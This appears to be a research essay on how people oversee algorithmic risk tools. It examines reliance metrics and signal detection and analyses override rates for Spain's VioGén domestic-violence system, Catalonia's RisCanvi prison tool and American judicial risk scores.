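relative AI reliance = wrong first decisions changed to follow correct advice / all cases with a wrong first decision and correct advice

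relative self-reliance = correct first decisions kept despite wrong advice / all cases with a correct first decision and wrong advice

In the experiment, 199 people each judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The researchers chose the reviews so that half of the AI's advice was wrong. People who got only the advice had a relative AI reliance of 30% and a relative self-reliance of 72%, where the ideal is 100% on both.

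In the study by Schemmer and colleagues, people abandoned a correct answer for wrong advice 28% of the time and switched to correct advice 30% of the time. They were about equally likely to change their minds whether the advice was good or bad. Someone who gave way at random in three disagreements out of ten would have produced similar figures. This suggests that people could not recognise wrong advice, although Schemmer and colleagues take the 72% who kept a correct answer as a sign that they could.

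A second group also saw highlighting on the words that had influenced the advice. They switched to correct advice 39% of the time and to wrong advice 31% of the time, so they did distinguish a little between the two. But their final accuracy was only 56%, compared with 54% in the other group.

A combined score can rise even when people are no better at rejecting wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of cases in which people relied on advice appropriately by two to four percentage points, but people overrode wrong advice about 40% of the time with or without explanations.

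These measures need a record of what the person decided before seeing the recommendation, which few workplaces keep. Schoeffer and colleagues note that in many real settings the person sees the case and the recommendation together. Asking for an initial decision also changes the task, because people may stick with it after they see the recommendation.

### Oversight as signal detection

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, borrow another approach from the psychology of perception. Signal detection theory deals with people who have to notice something faint among distractions, and here the thing to notice is a wrong recommendation. The theory separates how well reviewers can tell wrong recommendations from correct ones, called sensitivity, from how much evidence they want before they override, called the criterion:

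sensitivity = z(c) − z(n)

criterion = −½ [z(c) + z(n)]

The function z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 5% becomes about −1.64. Sensitivity is 0 for someone who rejects correct and wrong recommendations equally often, like the random reviewer in the table. A higher criterion means the reviewer is more reluctant to override.

Imagine two reviewers of a tool that is wrong in 10% of cases. The first catches half of the errors and rejects 5% of the correct recommendations. The second catches 80% of the errors but rejects 21% of the correct recommendations. Both have a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.65, so they are equally good at telling correct recommendations from wrong ones. But the first agrees with the tool in 90.5% of cases and the second in about 73%. Ranking them by agreement rate would show only how willing each is to intervene.

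Which of them does the job better depends on what mistakes cost. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which applies the theory to people checking AI-assisted work, gives a formula for the best threshold. Leaving out any separate value for correct decisions, it is:

best threshold = (1 − e)/e × cost of a needless override / cost of a missed error

If 5% of recommendations are wrong, and missing an error is as bad as overriding needlessly, a reviewer should override only when what she has seen is at least 19 times as likely if the recommendation is wrong as if it is right. A careful reviewer of an accurate tool will therefore agree with it most of the time. But if missing an error is 19 times as bad as overriding needlessly, the threshold falls from 19 to 1, and even slight evidence of an error is enough to justify overriding. In a system like VioGén, where a missed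 error could leave a woman in serious danger, it makes sense for reviewers to raise risk levels fairly readily.

Overrides are an imperfect record of what reviewers notice. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) separates monitoring from intervention. To monitor, people must have the relevant information, detect it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they need permission, skill, willingness and a workable way to act. An officer who realises that a VioGén risk level is too high but cannot lower it will count as having missed the error, even though more training in spotting errors would not help her.

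Recommendations can also change how much evidence people require without visibly affecting their accuracy. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether sets of 16 words contained a given theme. Some worked alone, some received a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some could use AI to explore the evidence but got no recommendation.

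Neither overall accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups. But people who saw recommendations accepted a theme on weaker evidence than those who worked alone, especially when the recommendation came with an explanation. Those who explored the evidence without a recommendation required about as much evidence as people working alone, but they took about 49 seconds per puzzle, compared with 29 for people who got a recommendation without an explanation. Knowing more about the task made people better at telling real themes from false ones, but it did not affect how much evidence they required. The participants were members of the public solving word puzzles, so the size of the effect may not carry over to police officers or judges.

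## VioGén in Spain: how often police keep the computed risk level, and what that shows

Journalists, auditors and Spanish officials have repeated that police keep VioGén's computed risk level in 95% of cases. That figure comes from a 2014 doctoral thesis, and the ministry has redesigned the system three times since. The figure is also hard to interpret, because officers make many of their judgments before they see the computed level, and afterwards they may change it in only one direction.

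### From the complaint to police protection

VioGén started in July 2007 and covers all of Spain except Catalonia and the Basque Country, where police use their own tools. By January 2025 police had made more than 7.1 million assessments with it, according to the Interior Ministry's *Instrucción 1/2025*.

The procedure starts with the woman's account. The first form, the VPR5.0-H, which the ministry introduced in 2019, has 35 indicators in five groups: the history of violence, the man's characteristics, the woman's vulnerability, circumstances involving children, and aggravating factors. The police manual, the Gabinete de Coordinación y Estudios' *Guía de procedimiento 2020 VPR5.0-H y VPER4.1* (2020), describes each one. An officer can look some of them up, such as whether the man is under 24 or has a police record. Others depend largely on what the woman says, such as whether she thinks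 he could kill her or has told him in the past six months that she wants to leave.

The ministry tells officers to let the woman talk freely, to ask open questions where something is unclear, and to take the answers from her story rather than read the form out like a questionnaire. The whole process takes at least a couple of hours, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020).

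The software then adds up the weighted answers. The current weights are secret, but the lead developer, the psychologist Juan José López Ossorio, described in his doctoral thesis how he built the previous form, VPR4.0. Eticas' *Auditoría Externa de VioGén*, an outside audit from 2022, summarises the method. The developers took complaints from the autumn of 2015, followed them until the end of April 2016, built the model on 60% of the cases and tested it on the rest. They also picked 13 indicators they considered critical for homicide, doubled the weight of 12 of them, and gave the thirteenth, a mental disorder in the man, a fixed 3 points.

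In theory a case could score up to 77 points. "Low" began above 9.4 points, "medium" above 21.9, "high" above 34.7 and "extreme" above 45.3. The developers chose these thresholds to miss few repeat assaults, even if that meant many false alarms, but also to keep the number of women at each level in proportion to the police resources available. The officer sees only the level, not how close the case came to the next one. An officer who knew that a woman rated "low" had 21.8 points, just short of "medium", would have had good reason to look harder at her case.

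Since 2019, VioGén has run a second calculation on the same answers. Some women it had rated at the lowest levels were later killed, and the developers suspected that the factors that predict homicide differ from those that predict any new violence. They found that only 13 of the 35 indicators had a statistically significant link to homicide. The strongest was suicide threats by the man, which multiplied the odds by about eight. Economic or work problems in the previous six months multiplied them by about six.

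When this homicide scale (the H scale) indicates a high risk, the software marks the case as one "of special relevance" and automatically raises a low risk level to medium or high. It also recommends that the prosecutor and judge ask staff of the state institutes of forensic medicine for a more thorough forensic assessment.

Police measures depend on the risk level. At the lowest levels, officers discreetly check on the woman from time to time. AlgorithmWatch reports that at the highest, they may give her an alarm button, track the man's movements or guard her home. Ángeles Carmona, who headed the judiciary's domestic violence observatory, told AlgorithmWatch about a man in Seville who wore a tracking wristband because VioGén had rated him as high risk. Police saw the signal moving fast towards the woman's home and broke in as he was trying to suffocate her with a pillow.

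Police reassess each case with a follow-up form, the VPER. Under the 2019 rules, the deadline was 72 hours for extreme risk, 7 days for high, 30 for medium, 60 for low and 90 for what was then the lowest level, according to a poster by Martinez, Garcia and colleagues. Some of the form's 37 indicators record good signs, such as the man keeping his distance or joining a help programme. In the version Eticas describes, such answers subtracted points.

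### Officers may raise the level but not lower it

This rule predates the 2025 protocol. Martínez Garay's team at the University of Valencia described it in their report, and the 2020 manual allows officers to correct the automatic result upwards ("al alza") when they have information that justifies it. The ministry calls this method "adjusted actuarial" to stress that the estimate does not rest on the algorithm alone.

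The rule makes sense if the only aim is to protect women. The Valencia team point out that the ministry deliberately accepts many false alarms to avoid leaving a woman in danger without protection. They see no problem with this at the police stage, because the measures barely affect the man's rights. But the rule makes the record of overrides one-sided, because an officer who thinks a level is too high has to confirm it and wait for the follow-up form to lower it.

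*Instrucción 1/2025* took effect on 30 June 2025, along with the new platform, VioGén-2. It replaced six earlier instructions and abolished the lowest of the five risk levels, "not appreciated". It also groups together the cases that police find hardest to manage. "Persistent aggressors" are men who remain violent after a complaint or conviction involving another woman. "Resistant cases" are those where circumstances make it very difficult for police to protect the woman. VioGén-2 is meant to alert judges and prosecutors to the cases most likely to turn lethal.

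The 2025 text requires everyone with access to take and pass training in data protection and renew it periodically, and the police must keep a record of who attended. The ministry also promises training in risk assessment as part of the forces' existing programmes, but the opening instructions don't mention teaching officers when to distrust the computed level.

These redesigns make agreement rates from different years hard to compare. Since 2019 the homicide scale has raised some risk levels before the officer sees them, so the software now makes some of the corrections that officers once had to make. The override rate could have fallen for that reason alone, even if officers review the levels as carefully as before.

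Abolishing the bottom level has a similar effect. According to government statistics collected by Eticas, 68% of active cases were at "not appreciated" in 2015 and 45% in 2021. An officer who was uneasy about one of these cases could raise it one level to "low", but that override no longer exists because "low" is now the lowest level.

### Where the 95% comes from

AlgorithmWatch cited a 2014 study without naming it. Eticas identifies it as Jorge Zurita Bayona's thesis at the psychology faculty of the Universidad Autónoma de Madrid, *Violence against women: historical framework and prediction of the level of risk* (title translated). In 2024, Spanish officials told The New York Times that officers accept the scores about 95% of the time.

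Zurita had inside knowledge of the system. His *La lucha contra la violencia de género* (2013), published in the ministry's own journal a year before the thesis, described it at length. The ministry's later book on the tool, *La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja* (González Álvarez, López Ossorio and Muñoz Rivas, 2018), lists him first among its collaborators. These ties probably gave him access to data that outsiders could not get, and they make his figure more credible than a critic's estimate. They also mean that nobody outside the ministry's circle has checked it.

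AlgorithmWatch and Eticas repeat the percentage without giving the sample, the period or a definition of an unchanged level. The figure may cover only first assessments or include follow-ups. It may also count a level as unchanged when the officer redid the form and got a different result. These choices could easily change the rate by several percentage points.

Eticas is also inconsistent about what the 95% measures. In one place it writes that the level stays unaltered 95% of the time, and in another that 95% of police officers decided not to change it. Suppose 100 officers each assess 20 women, and each raises the level for one of them. Then 95% of the levels are unchanged, but every officer has overridden the software. If instead five of the officers raise every level and the other 95 raise none, then 95% of levels are unchanged and 95% of officers changed nothing, so most of the force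 may be rubber-stamping. The figure probably refers to cases, since AlgorithmWatch's wording and most of Eticas's does.

Eticas also introduces the 95% figure with the words "our data show", although it comes from Zurita. The same sentence appears in the audit's English version, Eticas (2024). A reader who finds the figure in three or four places could easily mistake the repeats for separate measurements.

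There seems to be no newer published count. The figure officials gave The New York Times could come from new data, but it could just as well be the old number, and it would be a slight coincidence if the rate had stayed the same through two redesigns of the form. The caseload has changed a great deal. In March 2013 police were following 15,756 cases at the four levels from low to extreme, 81% of them low. By 2021 there were 69,469 active cases, a count that also includes the "not appreciated" level.

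Eticas adds that overworked officers override the computed risk level less often, citing a 2020 article by Estévez Mendoza on the pandemic. That is plausible, but Eticas gives no figures and admits it has no data on how workload affects the women.

The ministry could resolve most of this uncertainty by publishing a table comparing computed and final risk levels for each year and police force. It could probably produce one, since its database exists to track every case.

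### Does 95% mean that VioGén is really automatic?

Since 2015, Spanish law has required a designated body to supervise fully automated administrative decisions and, where appropriate, audit them. The ministry calls VioGén a recommendation system, so this rule does not apply to it. Eticas argues that because police accept its risk level 95% of the time, VioGén is in practice an automated system with "minimal and inconsistent" human supervision, and that the law should require independent audits of such systems.

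The demand for an independent audit is justified however often officers override VioGén, because the system helps decide which women get police protection. Eticas had been asking the ministry for access since 2018 and had not received the data. But the argument based on the 95% rate is weak because, as the previous section showed, a careful reviewer and a careless one can produce the same rate, depending on how often the tool is wrong.

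If officers had raised 5% of all the risk levels VioGén has computed since 2007, they would have made about 356,000 upgrades. That many interventions would make it hard to call the system automatic, but the 5% rate is old and may well not hold for the whole period, and nobody knows how many of the upgrades were justified.

A more useful recommendation from Eticas is that officers write down why they accept a level, as well as why they raise it, and send those reasons to the judge with the score. At present, the judge can't learn anything about the officer's thinking from a confirmed level.

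### How much the officer decides before the level appears

The Valencia team interviewed two policewomen, one who takes complaints and one who has protected women afterwards. Both said that practically every item on the form requires the officer to make a judgement, however well the manual describes it, and that the officer's prejudices inevitably influence that judgement. The head of the forensic assessment unit in Valencia agreed.

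The team give the example of forced sex. A woman agrees to sex without protest, and the man neither threatens nor hits her. But the last few times she refused, he screamed insults at her, and she is afraid he will do it again. Officers would disagree about whether to tick the item. They would also disagree about whether behaviour is "controlling", which depends partly on what each officer considers normal in a relationship.

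So the human contribution to a VioGén level is much larger than 5%. Two officers who never override the computed level can still give the same woman different levels because they interpret her story differently. An officer who is worried about a woman can also answer "yes" to doubtful items and get a higher level without an override. Nobody knows how often this happens, but it would raise the agreement rate.

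In the last two items of the follow-up form, officers record how the woman rates her own risk and whether they agree with her. An officer who shares her fear can therefore say so on the form, which makes an override less necessary. The 95% figure doesn't count this use of discretion.

An officer can fill in the form carefully and still confirm the computed risk level without reviewing it. If the form has no item for what makes a case dangerous, the level won't reflect that danger, and the officer can correct for it only by reconsidering the level itself.

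Sometimes the police never get the information they need, so neither the form nor the review can help. Carmona recalled a woman who reported her husband for stealing her car keys and was too frightened to say anything else. He killed her the next day. The Valencia team's interviewees also stressed that some women are ashamed when they report and some have not decided whether to leave the man.

Officers who know how to listen will learn more from such an interview. The two policewomen praised the ministry's courses but said there were too few places for everyone. According to Eticas, about 27,000 officers take part in VioGén follow-up and only 2,000 of them specialise in gender violence. Critics told AlgorithmWatch that some untrained officers rely blindly on the result. That is a more direct allegation of rubber-stamping than the 95% figure, but no one has measured how often it happens.

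Officers must note on the form which sources they consulted. An auditor could count these sources without reopening any cases, and would learn more from them than from the agreement rate. If most files list only the woman's account, most officers had little independent information with which to question the risk level. If many files list three or four sources, the assessments were at least serious.

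### When forensic staff assessed the same cases again

Since 2020, judges have been able to ask staff at the forensic institutes for their own assessment, which is the closest thing to a second opinion on VioGén levels. In 117 such reassessments from 2021 and 2022, the level stayed the same in 53 cases (45.3%), rose in 40 (34.2%) and fell in 24 (20.5%).

Specialists change more than half of the risk levels and police officers change one in twenty, but the two figures measure different things, for several reasons. The gap between them therefore doesn't show that officers miss nearly all the levels that need changing.

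- Judges choose which cases to send, and the software itself recommends a forensic assessment when it suspects a risk of homicide or a danger to children. These are likely to be unusually serious or unclear cases, in which people would disagree more than they do over an average complaint.
- Forensic staff work days later and in more depth. By then the woman may be calmer and able to say more, and new facts may have come up. The Valencia team make the same point: a different forensic result does not necessarily mean that the police did their job badly.
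- The forensic staff also use the VPR form, so a different level can simply mean different answers to the same items. That would be a disagreement about the inputs. An officer's override is a disagreement with the result, given the inputs.
- The institutes have access to VioGén, so their staff can see what the police concluded. That could pull their assessments towards the police level, in which case a blind comparison would have found even more disagreement.

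The results still show disagreement in both directions. The specialists rated 24 of the 117 cases lower than the police did and 40 higher, but officers using VioGén can only raise the computed level, not lower it. If the officers had held exactly the specialists' views when they saw that level, they could have recorded the 40 upgrades but not the 24 downgrades, and the official agreement rate would have been 66% instead of 45%. A rule like VioGén's therefore hides a good part of the disagreement when people differ from the software in both directions.

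Risk levels also often change when someone reassesses a case with more time and information. Police therefore have reason to treat the first level as provisional, as the system of regular follow-ups is designed to do.

### How often the lowest levels turn out to be wrong

Whether 5% is too few overrides depends on how many levels are too low. The most favourable evidence for VioGén is a 2016 validation study by López Ossorio and others, which the Valencia team reanalysed. It followed 407 cases and counted new complaints against the same man. For the analysis, the researchers put everything from "low" upwards into one group:

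| Level on the first form | New complaint within three months | No new complaint | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, medium or high | 17 | 179 | 196 |
| Not appreciated | 3 | 208 | 211 |
| Total | 20 | 387 | 407 |

Of the women rated "not appreciated", the lowest risk level, 98.5% made no new complaint within three months. But 95% of all the women in the study made none, so rating every woman safe would have been right 95% of the time. Comparing the groups is more informative. About 1 in 70 women at the lowest level made a new complaint, compared with about 1 in 12 women at higher levels.

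Three months is also a short follow-up period. By six months, new complaints in the whole sample had risen from 20 to 49. The study also counts only incidents that reached the police. A woman who felt disbelieved the first time may not report further abuse, and her case will then look like a correct low rating.

The table shows how hard it is for an officer to override the computed level well. Of 211 women at the bottom level, 3 will make a new complaint within three months. If the officer raises the level in 5% of these cases, she upgrades about 10 women, and choosing them at random would give her about a one-in-seven chance of including any of the three. To do better, she has to know something that the form does not capture. In most cases she may not, and then keeping the level is the right decision.

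People usually cite homicides as evidence against VioGén. In judicial reviews of 98 women killed by a partner or former partner after an assessment, 55 had scored negligible or low risk. In 2014, the newspaper El Mundo reported, from a leaked document of the General Council of the Judiciary, that 14 of the 15 women killed that year who had previously reported the man were at the lowest risk levels.

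These numbers are terrible, but the levels still seem related to the danger of homicide. In every year from 2015 to 2021, between 87% and 94% of active cases were rated "not appreciated" or "low". If the levels were unrelated to that danger, around 90 of the 98 women killed should have been in those two groups, but 55 were. The other 43 were rated medium or higher, although women at those levels were a small minority of the caseload and had more police protection. The comparison is rough because it compares women who died with all active cases, but the gap is large.

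The homicide files contain very little about police review. The judicial reviews for 2019 and 2020 each mention one case in which an officer had raised the level. These cases show that officers sometimes raised the level when the danger was real, but two mentions are too few to calculate a rate. Where a woman had a low level that nobody raised, the review usually doesn't show whether an officer considered the risk carefully and misjudged it, or never considered it.

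Martínez Garay's team in Valencia warn against judging VioGén mainly by its failure to predict killings. López Ossorio puts the chance that a woman is killed after reporting at about one in ten thousand. Even a homicide scale that caught every future killing and wrongly flagged just 1% of the other women, far better than any real tool, would flag about 100 women in 10,000 to find one. The team conclude that no risk assessment can reasonably be expected to prevent every such death, and they credit the ministry with a serious effort to predict them better. Antonio Pueyo, a psychologist who has advised VioGén from the start, likewise wants people to judge it by new assaults rather than killings.

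It is unfair to call an officer a rubber stamp for failing to identify the one woman in ten thousand who will be killed if a tool built on years of homicide files can't identify her either.

A reasonable reply is that states can't treat homicides as statistical noise, because the Istanbul Convention, the European treaty on violence against women, specifically requires them to reduce the risk of death. Some victims' groups go further and say the low level should not exist, because reporting a man is one of the most dangerous things a woman can do. In their view, "low" is never accurate, even when an officer confirms it. The ministry made part of this change in 2025, when it dropped the level whose name suggested no risk.

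The tool and its reviewers can also help only in cases that reach the police. About 70% of the women killed by partners had never reported the man, according to the Valencia team. Since 2019, police have had to investigate and assess every case they learn of, even without a complaint.

Reviewers would do better to target systematic errors than rare killings. Both outside teams looked for such errors, but their data were poor. Eticas studied 126 women killed by men they had reported, and counted a case as a miss if the woman had received no police protection. By that measure, the miss rate was 44 percentage points higher for women without children than for mothers. But police protection is only a proxy for the risk level, and the cases go back to 2009, so most predate the current form.

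The Valencia team found signs that women born outside Spain got less protection, or less effective protection, but they stress that their data were incomplete. If either pattern is real, the risk level would be too low, and the existing rules allow officers to raise it. Officers would first have to know about the pattern, which requires the ministry to look for it or let others do so.

### What judges do with the level

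The police send the form and the risk level to the court, where judges decide on restraining orders and sometimes on pre-trial detention. In court, a level that is too high can lead to a man's detention, so the ministry's preference for false alarms is much harder to defend. Most women rated at high or extreme risk do not suffer a new recorded assault, partly because police protect them. The Valencia team think a level good enough to justify sending a patrol may not be good enough to justify detention.

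The judges the researchers interviewed treat the risk level as one input among several. As far as the team could find out, judges do not see it as decisive and courts do not use it automatically. The researchers found so few decisions mentioning VioGén in legal databases that they had to ask the regional high court in Valencia for access to more. The score could still influence judges who rarely mention it, but they do not behave like people who let a computer decide for them. Unlike the police, judges can depart from the level in either direction and can hear both sides. The researchers worry that courts will rely on it more in future.

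A case from Castellón shows how a low risk level can contribute to a harmful decision even when it is only one input. In February 2018 a psychologist, Itziar P., reported threats from her husband. She had recordings in which he said they would all end up dead and he would take away what she loved most. She also said he had slapped their six-year-old daughter. The officer entered her answers, and the resulting risk level was low. Itziar P. asked the court to stop her husband's visits with the children, but the judge refused, partly because of the low level. That September he killed both daughters while they were staying with him.

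The officer could have raised the level, since the power to override is meant for information like those threats. But the software estimated the risk that the man would be violent to Itziar P. again, and the form was not yet designed to assess the danger to the children. The judge therefore had to decide about the children using a risk level calculated for their mother. In March 2019 the ministry added specific alerts for children at risk.

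## How often people follow algorithmic recommendations elsewhere

Prison staff in Catalonia change a computed risk level in 1% to 5% of cases, about as rarely as officers reportedly do in VioGén. Judges in Pennsylvania mostly ignore the tool the state built for them, while judges in a Wisconsin court followed a bail recommendation 70% of the time. These figures measure different things, and much of the gap between them probably comes from differences in what the reviewers were agreeing to.

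### RisCanvi in Catalan prisons

Catalonia has used the RisCanvi tool in its prisons since 2009. It estimates five risks: self-harm, violence inside prison, breaking the terms of leave, violent reoffending and, in the current version, reoffending of any kind. In 2022 it affected the cases of about 7,713 people, according to an Eticas audit reported by Euronews (2024). Staff usually begin with a ten-item screening form, which gives a result of low or high. If any risk comes out high, or if the prisoner's offence was violent, they fill in a 43-item form that gives low, medium or high. They repeat the assessment every six months.

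*Informe Tiresias* (2024), Dribia Data Research's audit for the Catalan government, describes how the screening form for violence inside prison is scored. A prisoner gets 3 points each for a history of violence, bad conduct in prison and a drug or alcohol problem, and 2 points for a lack of money. Prisoners who have already been sentenced lose 3 points. The threshold for high risk is 5 points, so a sentenced prisoner with a violent past and no money scores 2 and counts as low risk.

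About 750 people work with RisCanvi. About 100 of them are "validators", usually the heads of the teams of psychologists, lawyers, educators and social workers who gather the evidence for each of the 43 items on the form. A validator closes the assessment and can change the risk level the form produces.

Jordi Camps, a senior official in the Catalan prison service, said in AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* that RisCanvi's result matches the validators' decision "in 95% of cases, if not more". Pascual (2021), in *RisCanvi*, an article for El País, reports him as saying that staff change the result in only 1% of cases. Martínez Garay's team in Valencia cite another press article from the same year, which reported that staff had changed 3.2% of evaluations by hand.

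All three could describe the same behaviour. Each full assessment produces a separate level for each of five types of risk. If a validator who disagrees usually changes just one level, then changing 3.2% of evaluations means changing about 0.6% of levels, which an official might well round to 1%.

The rate could also be higher than 3.2%, depending on which evaluations the journalists counted. Martínez Garay's team describe manual changes only for the full 43-item form, since the screening result is pure arithmetic. Dribia counted 104,604 full assessments and 70,270 screenings between 2010 and 2021. If the 3.2% covers both, staff changed about 5% of the assessments they could change. But the article that reported the 3.2% put the total number of uses at 89,000, which is closer to the number of full assessments alone. If only those were counted, 3.2% is the right rate.

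In the Dribia audit, the auditors also rebuilt the algorithms from the documentation and ran them on the old cases. Their copy gave a different risk level from the original software in 0.3% to 8% of assessments, depending on the type of risk and the form. They suspected a quirk in the code or the data. These percentages compare two versions of the software, so they don't measure how often validators disagree with the algorithm.

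The audit is more useful for judging whether 5% is a lot. If only a "high" rating counts as a prediction of violence inside prison, the full form's result differed from what happened over the next six months in 26% of assessments. If validators had changed 5% of those levels and been right every time, they would have corrected about a fifth of the mismatches. That is an upper limit that staff can't be expected to reach. Most of the mismatches were prisoners rated high who had no recorded violent incident, and some of them may have avoided violence because staff took precautions.

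The RisCanvi risk level that a validator approves goes into a report for the people who decide on leave, open conditions or parole, and they can depart from it. A psychologist in the prison service told Pascual that a prisoner at high risk may still get out, perhaps for a shorter leave or with an electronic tag. Martínez Garay's team found that prosecutors attach great importance to medium and high levels when these decisions reach a court, despite the many false alarms. Measuring agreement with RisCanvi therefore requires two rates, one for validators and one for the boards and judges who use the level afterwards, but the published figures cover only validators.

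They also leave out prisoners who had no current assessment. In February 2025 the Catalan newspaper Ara reported on a study of 7,302 prisoners involved in violent incidents. Nearly four in five of them (5,785) had no valid risk assessment at the time, so there was no up-to-date risk level for anyone to accept or reject.

### Judges who are free to ignore the score

Judges in the Basque Country have received results from the EPV-R, the revised Basque police scale, since 2010. As in VioGén, police may raise the result but not lower it before it goes to court. The judge in María's case set aside a low score and proposed a new restraining order against a man who had already been under one.

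A single case can't show how often judges follow the scale, and Valdivia and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had examined how judges and the scale affect each other. The scale's accuracy gives some idea of how often a careful judge would disagree with it. At the recommended threshold, the original version correctly classified 73.1% of its developers' cases as severe or less severe. A judge who corrected every mistake in that sample would have disagreed with the score in about 27% of cases. If Basque judges agree with the score much more often than 73% of the time, and it is still about as accurate as it was then, they must be letting some mistakes through. The developers didn't publish the accuracy of the revised scale, so this benchmark is uncertain.

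Pennsylvania has the best-documented case of judges ignoring a tool. Its Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument came into use in July 2020, ten years after the state legislature ordered one. The software adds up points for age, gender, earlier convictions and type of offence to give a score from 0 to 18. Judges never see the score, because the state's sentencing commission took it off the form after years of public protest. The form instead has a small box that reads "Additional Information" for defendants at low or high risk and "NA" for everyone else. The tool doesn't recommend a sentence; "Additional Information" means that the judge should consider ordering a background report before sentencing.

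For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 criminal court judges in five counties. Only two said they regularly consulted the tool, and neither could recall a case in which it affected their decision to order a report. Pruss had approached 86 judges, and those who agreed to talk probably knew more about such tools than their colleagues, so the true share of users may be even lower. The commission's own data support her finding, since judges did not noticeably change how often they ordered reports after the tool arrived.

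The judges mainly complained that the tool was no use to them. Most had already settled on ordering a report in every trial case, only in serious cases, or almost never. Nearly half thought the reports themselves unhelpful, because in many counties they contain little that a judge can't learn by talking to the defendant. A report can also take 60 days or longer, and one judge refused to let a defendant "sit 8 more weeks in jail because some computer program said so".

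Kentucky judges also resisted a tool used at the bail stage. According to an earlier study that Pruss summarises, they overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones, and the reform did not increase the number of people released. This shows that judges disagreed with the tool often enough to matter, but the result concerns releases and can't be used to calculate an override rate.

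Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on risk scores in bail, sentencing and parole decisions, most of it American. Three of the recent studies they discuss report frequent overrides. One is the Wisconsin trial, which found 70% agreement. Another concerns a sentencing tool that Virginia introduced in 2003 to identify people who could safely avoid prison. The researchers found that the tool's influence on judges weakened over time, the opposite of what we would expect if judges gradually stopped thinking for themselves.

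### What happens to decisions after a tool arrives

Some researchers study whether decisions changed, rather than whether people agreed with the recommendations. The largest summary that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi discuss is a 2019 meta-analysis by Viljoen and colleagues, which pooled 22 observational studies. After risk tools were introduced, the odds of incarceration were 0.63 times as high as before, and the odds of reoffending were 0.85 times as high. The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If courts had been locking up half of all defendants, the first change would reduce that to about 39%. If 30% of people had been reoffending, the second would reduce that to about 27%.

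Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call these reductions small, although a drop from 50% to 39% would matter a great deal to the defendants. The bigger problem is that the tools may not have caused the reductions. Viljoen and colleagues judged that more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias and rated the overall strength of the evidence as low. A state that adopts a risk tool often already wants to send fewer people to prison, and may change its bail rules or train its judges at the same time. Anyone who simply compared the years before and after would attribute the combined effect of these changes to the tool.

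Even a reliable effect on incarceration wouldn't show how often judges agreed with the tool, since they could often reject its recommendations and still decide many cases differently because of it.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the available evidence does not suggest over-reliance and should calm fears about automation bias in the courts. That seems fair for American judges with an advisory score, but it would be a mistake to extend the conclusion to Catalan validators or Spanish police officers, who do a different job under different rules.

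| System | Cases or people | What the figure counts | Result | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi, Catalan prisons | Not stated | Validator's decision matches the algorithm's result | 95% or more | A prison service official, to AlgorithmWatch |
| RisCanvi | Not stated | Staff change the result | 1% | The same official, in Pascual |
| RisCanvi | Evaluations since 2009, possibly only full ones | Staff change an evaluation by hand | 3.2% | Press article cited by Martínez Garay |
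| EPV-R, Basque courts | One case from 2018 | Judge treats a low-risk case as high-risk | No rate | Valdivia and colleagues |
| Sentencing tool, Pennsylvania | 15 judges | Judge regularly consults the tool | 2 of 15 | Pruss |
| Bail score, Wisconsin | Cases with a visible score, in a trial of 1,891 | Judge's decision follows the recommendation | 70% | Trial researchers, cited by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi |

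The high figures in the table come from the press or from an official of the body that runs the tool, and none comes with an explanation of how it was measured. The low figures come from academics. Officials may quote an agreement rate mainly when it is high, and researchers may look for places where a reform has failed. The sample of systems is too small and haphazard to support an average.

### What the reviewer is agreeing to

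RisCanvi validators and VioGén officers confirm a risk level, whereas American judges decide whether to release someone or how long a sentence should be. Judges weigh risk, but in sentencing they also consider just punishment and deterring others. They can therefore depart from a score they believe, as child protection workers in Allegheny County can. Judges might agree far more than 70% of the time if they were asked only whether the risk level was right.

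Like VioGén officers, the Catalan validators see a level computed from their own team's answers. For the item on employment problems, for example, staff have to decide whether a man with a string of short jobs has a bad attitude to work or couldn't find anything permanent, and they can answer "yes", "no" or "possibly". Carlos Castillo, a computer scientist who has studied RisCanvi, told Pascual that people who make the prediction from the same 43 items do about as well as the algorithm. Similar accuracy makes a high rate of sincere agreement more plausible, though it doesn't prove that people and software pick out the same prisoners.

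Chance alone would produce much less agreement than the 95% or more reported. Among 2,514 people who left Catalan prisons in 2016, RisCanvi rated about 73% as having a low risk of violent reoffending, 17% a medium risk and 10% a high risk. Two people who assigned risk levels at random in those proportions would agree about 57% of the time. The additional agreement must come from shared information or deference, but the published figures are not enough to separate the two.

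Judges are in a different position because the score is only one of many things in the courtroom that could influence them. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 1975 study in which judges said they weighed many factors when setting bail but seemed to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. In a later experiment, a rule with only two factors best described how three-quarters of the participants decided. Even an accurate risk score will have little effect on a judge who already relies on two other factors.

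### Defaults, permission, blame and trust

In the Catalan and Spanish systems, the computed level stands if the reviewer does nothing. In Pennsylvania, if the judge does nothing, no report arrives and sentencing goes ahead as before. Reviewers and judges both mostly did what took less effort, which fits the idea that defaults drive agreement. Judges' confidence in their own judgment would not by itself explain why experienced Catalan professionals so rarely change the computed level, even though they can. But the systems differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. A proper test would keep the tool and the staff the same and change only what happens when nobody acts.

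Needing someone's permission should also make overrides rarer, as it may in Allegheny County. Of the 750 or so people who work with RisCanvi, only the validators can close an assessment. A social worker who thinks a level is wrong has to persuade a validator, and if she fails, her disagreement won't be counted as an override. Having to write down a reason for overriding could have the same effect, since it adds work only to that choice. None of the figures in the table compares the same reviewers with and without this requirement, so its effect on these rates is a guess.

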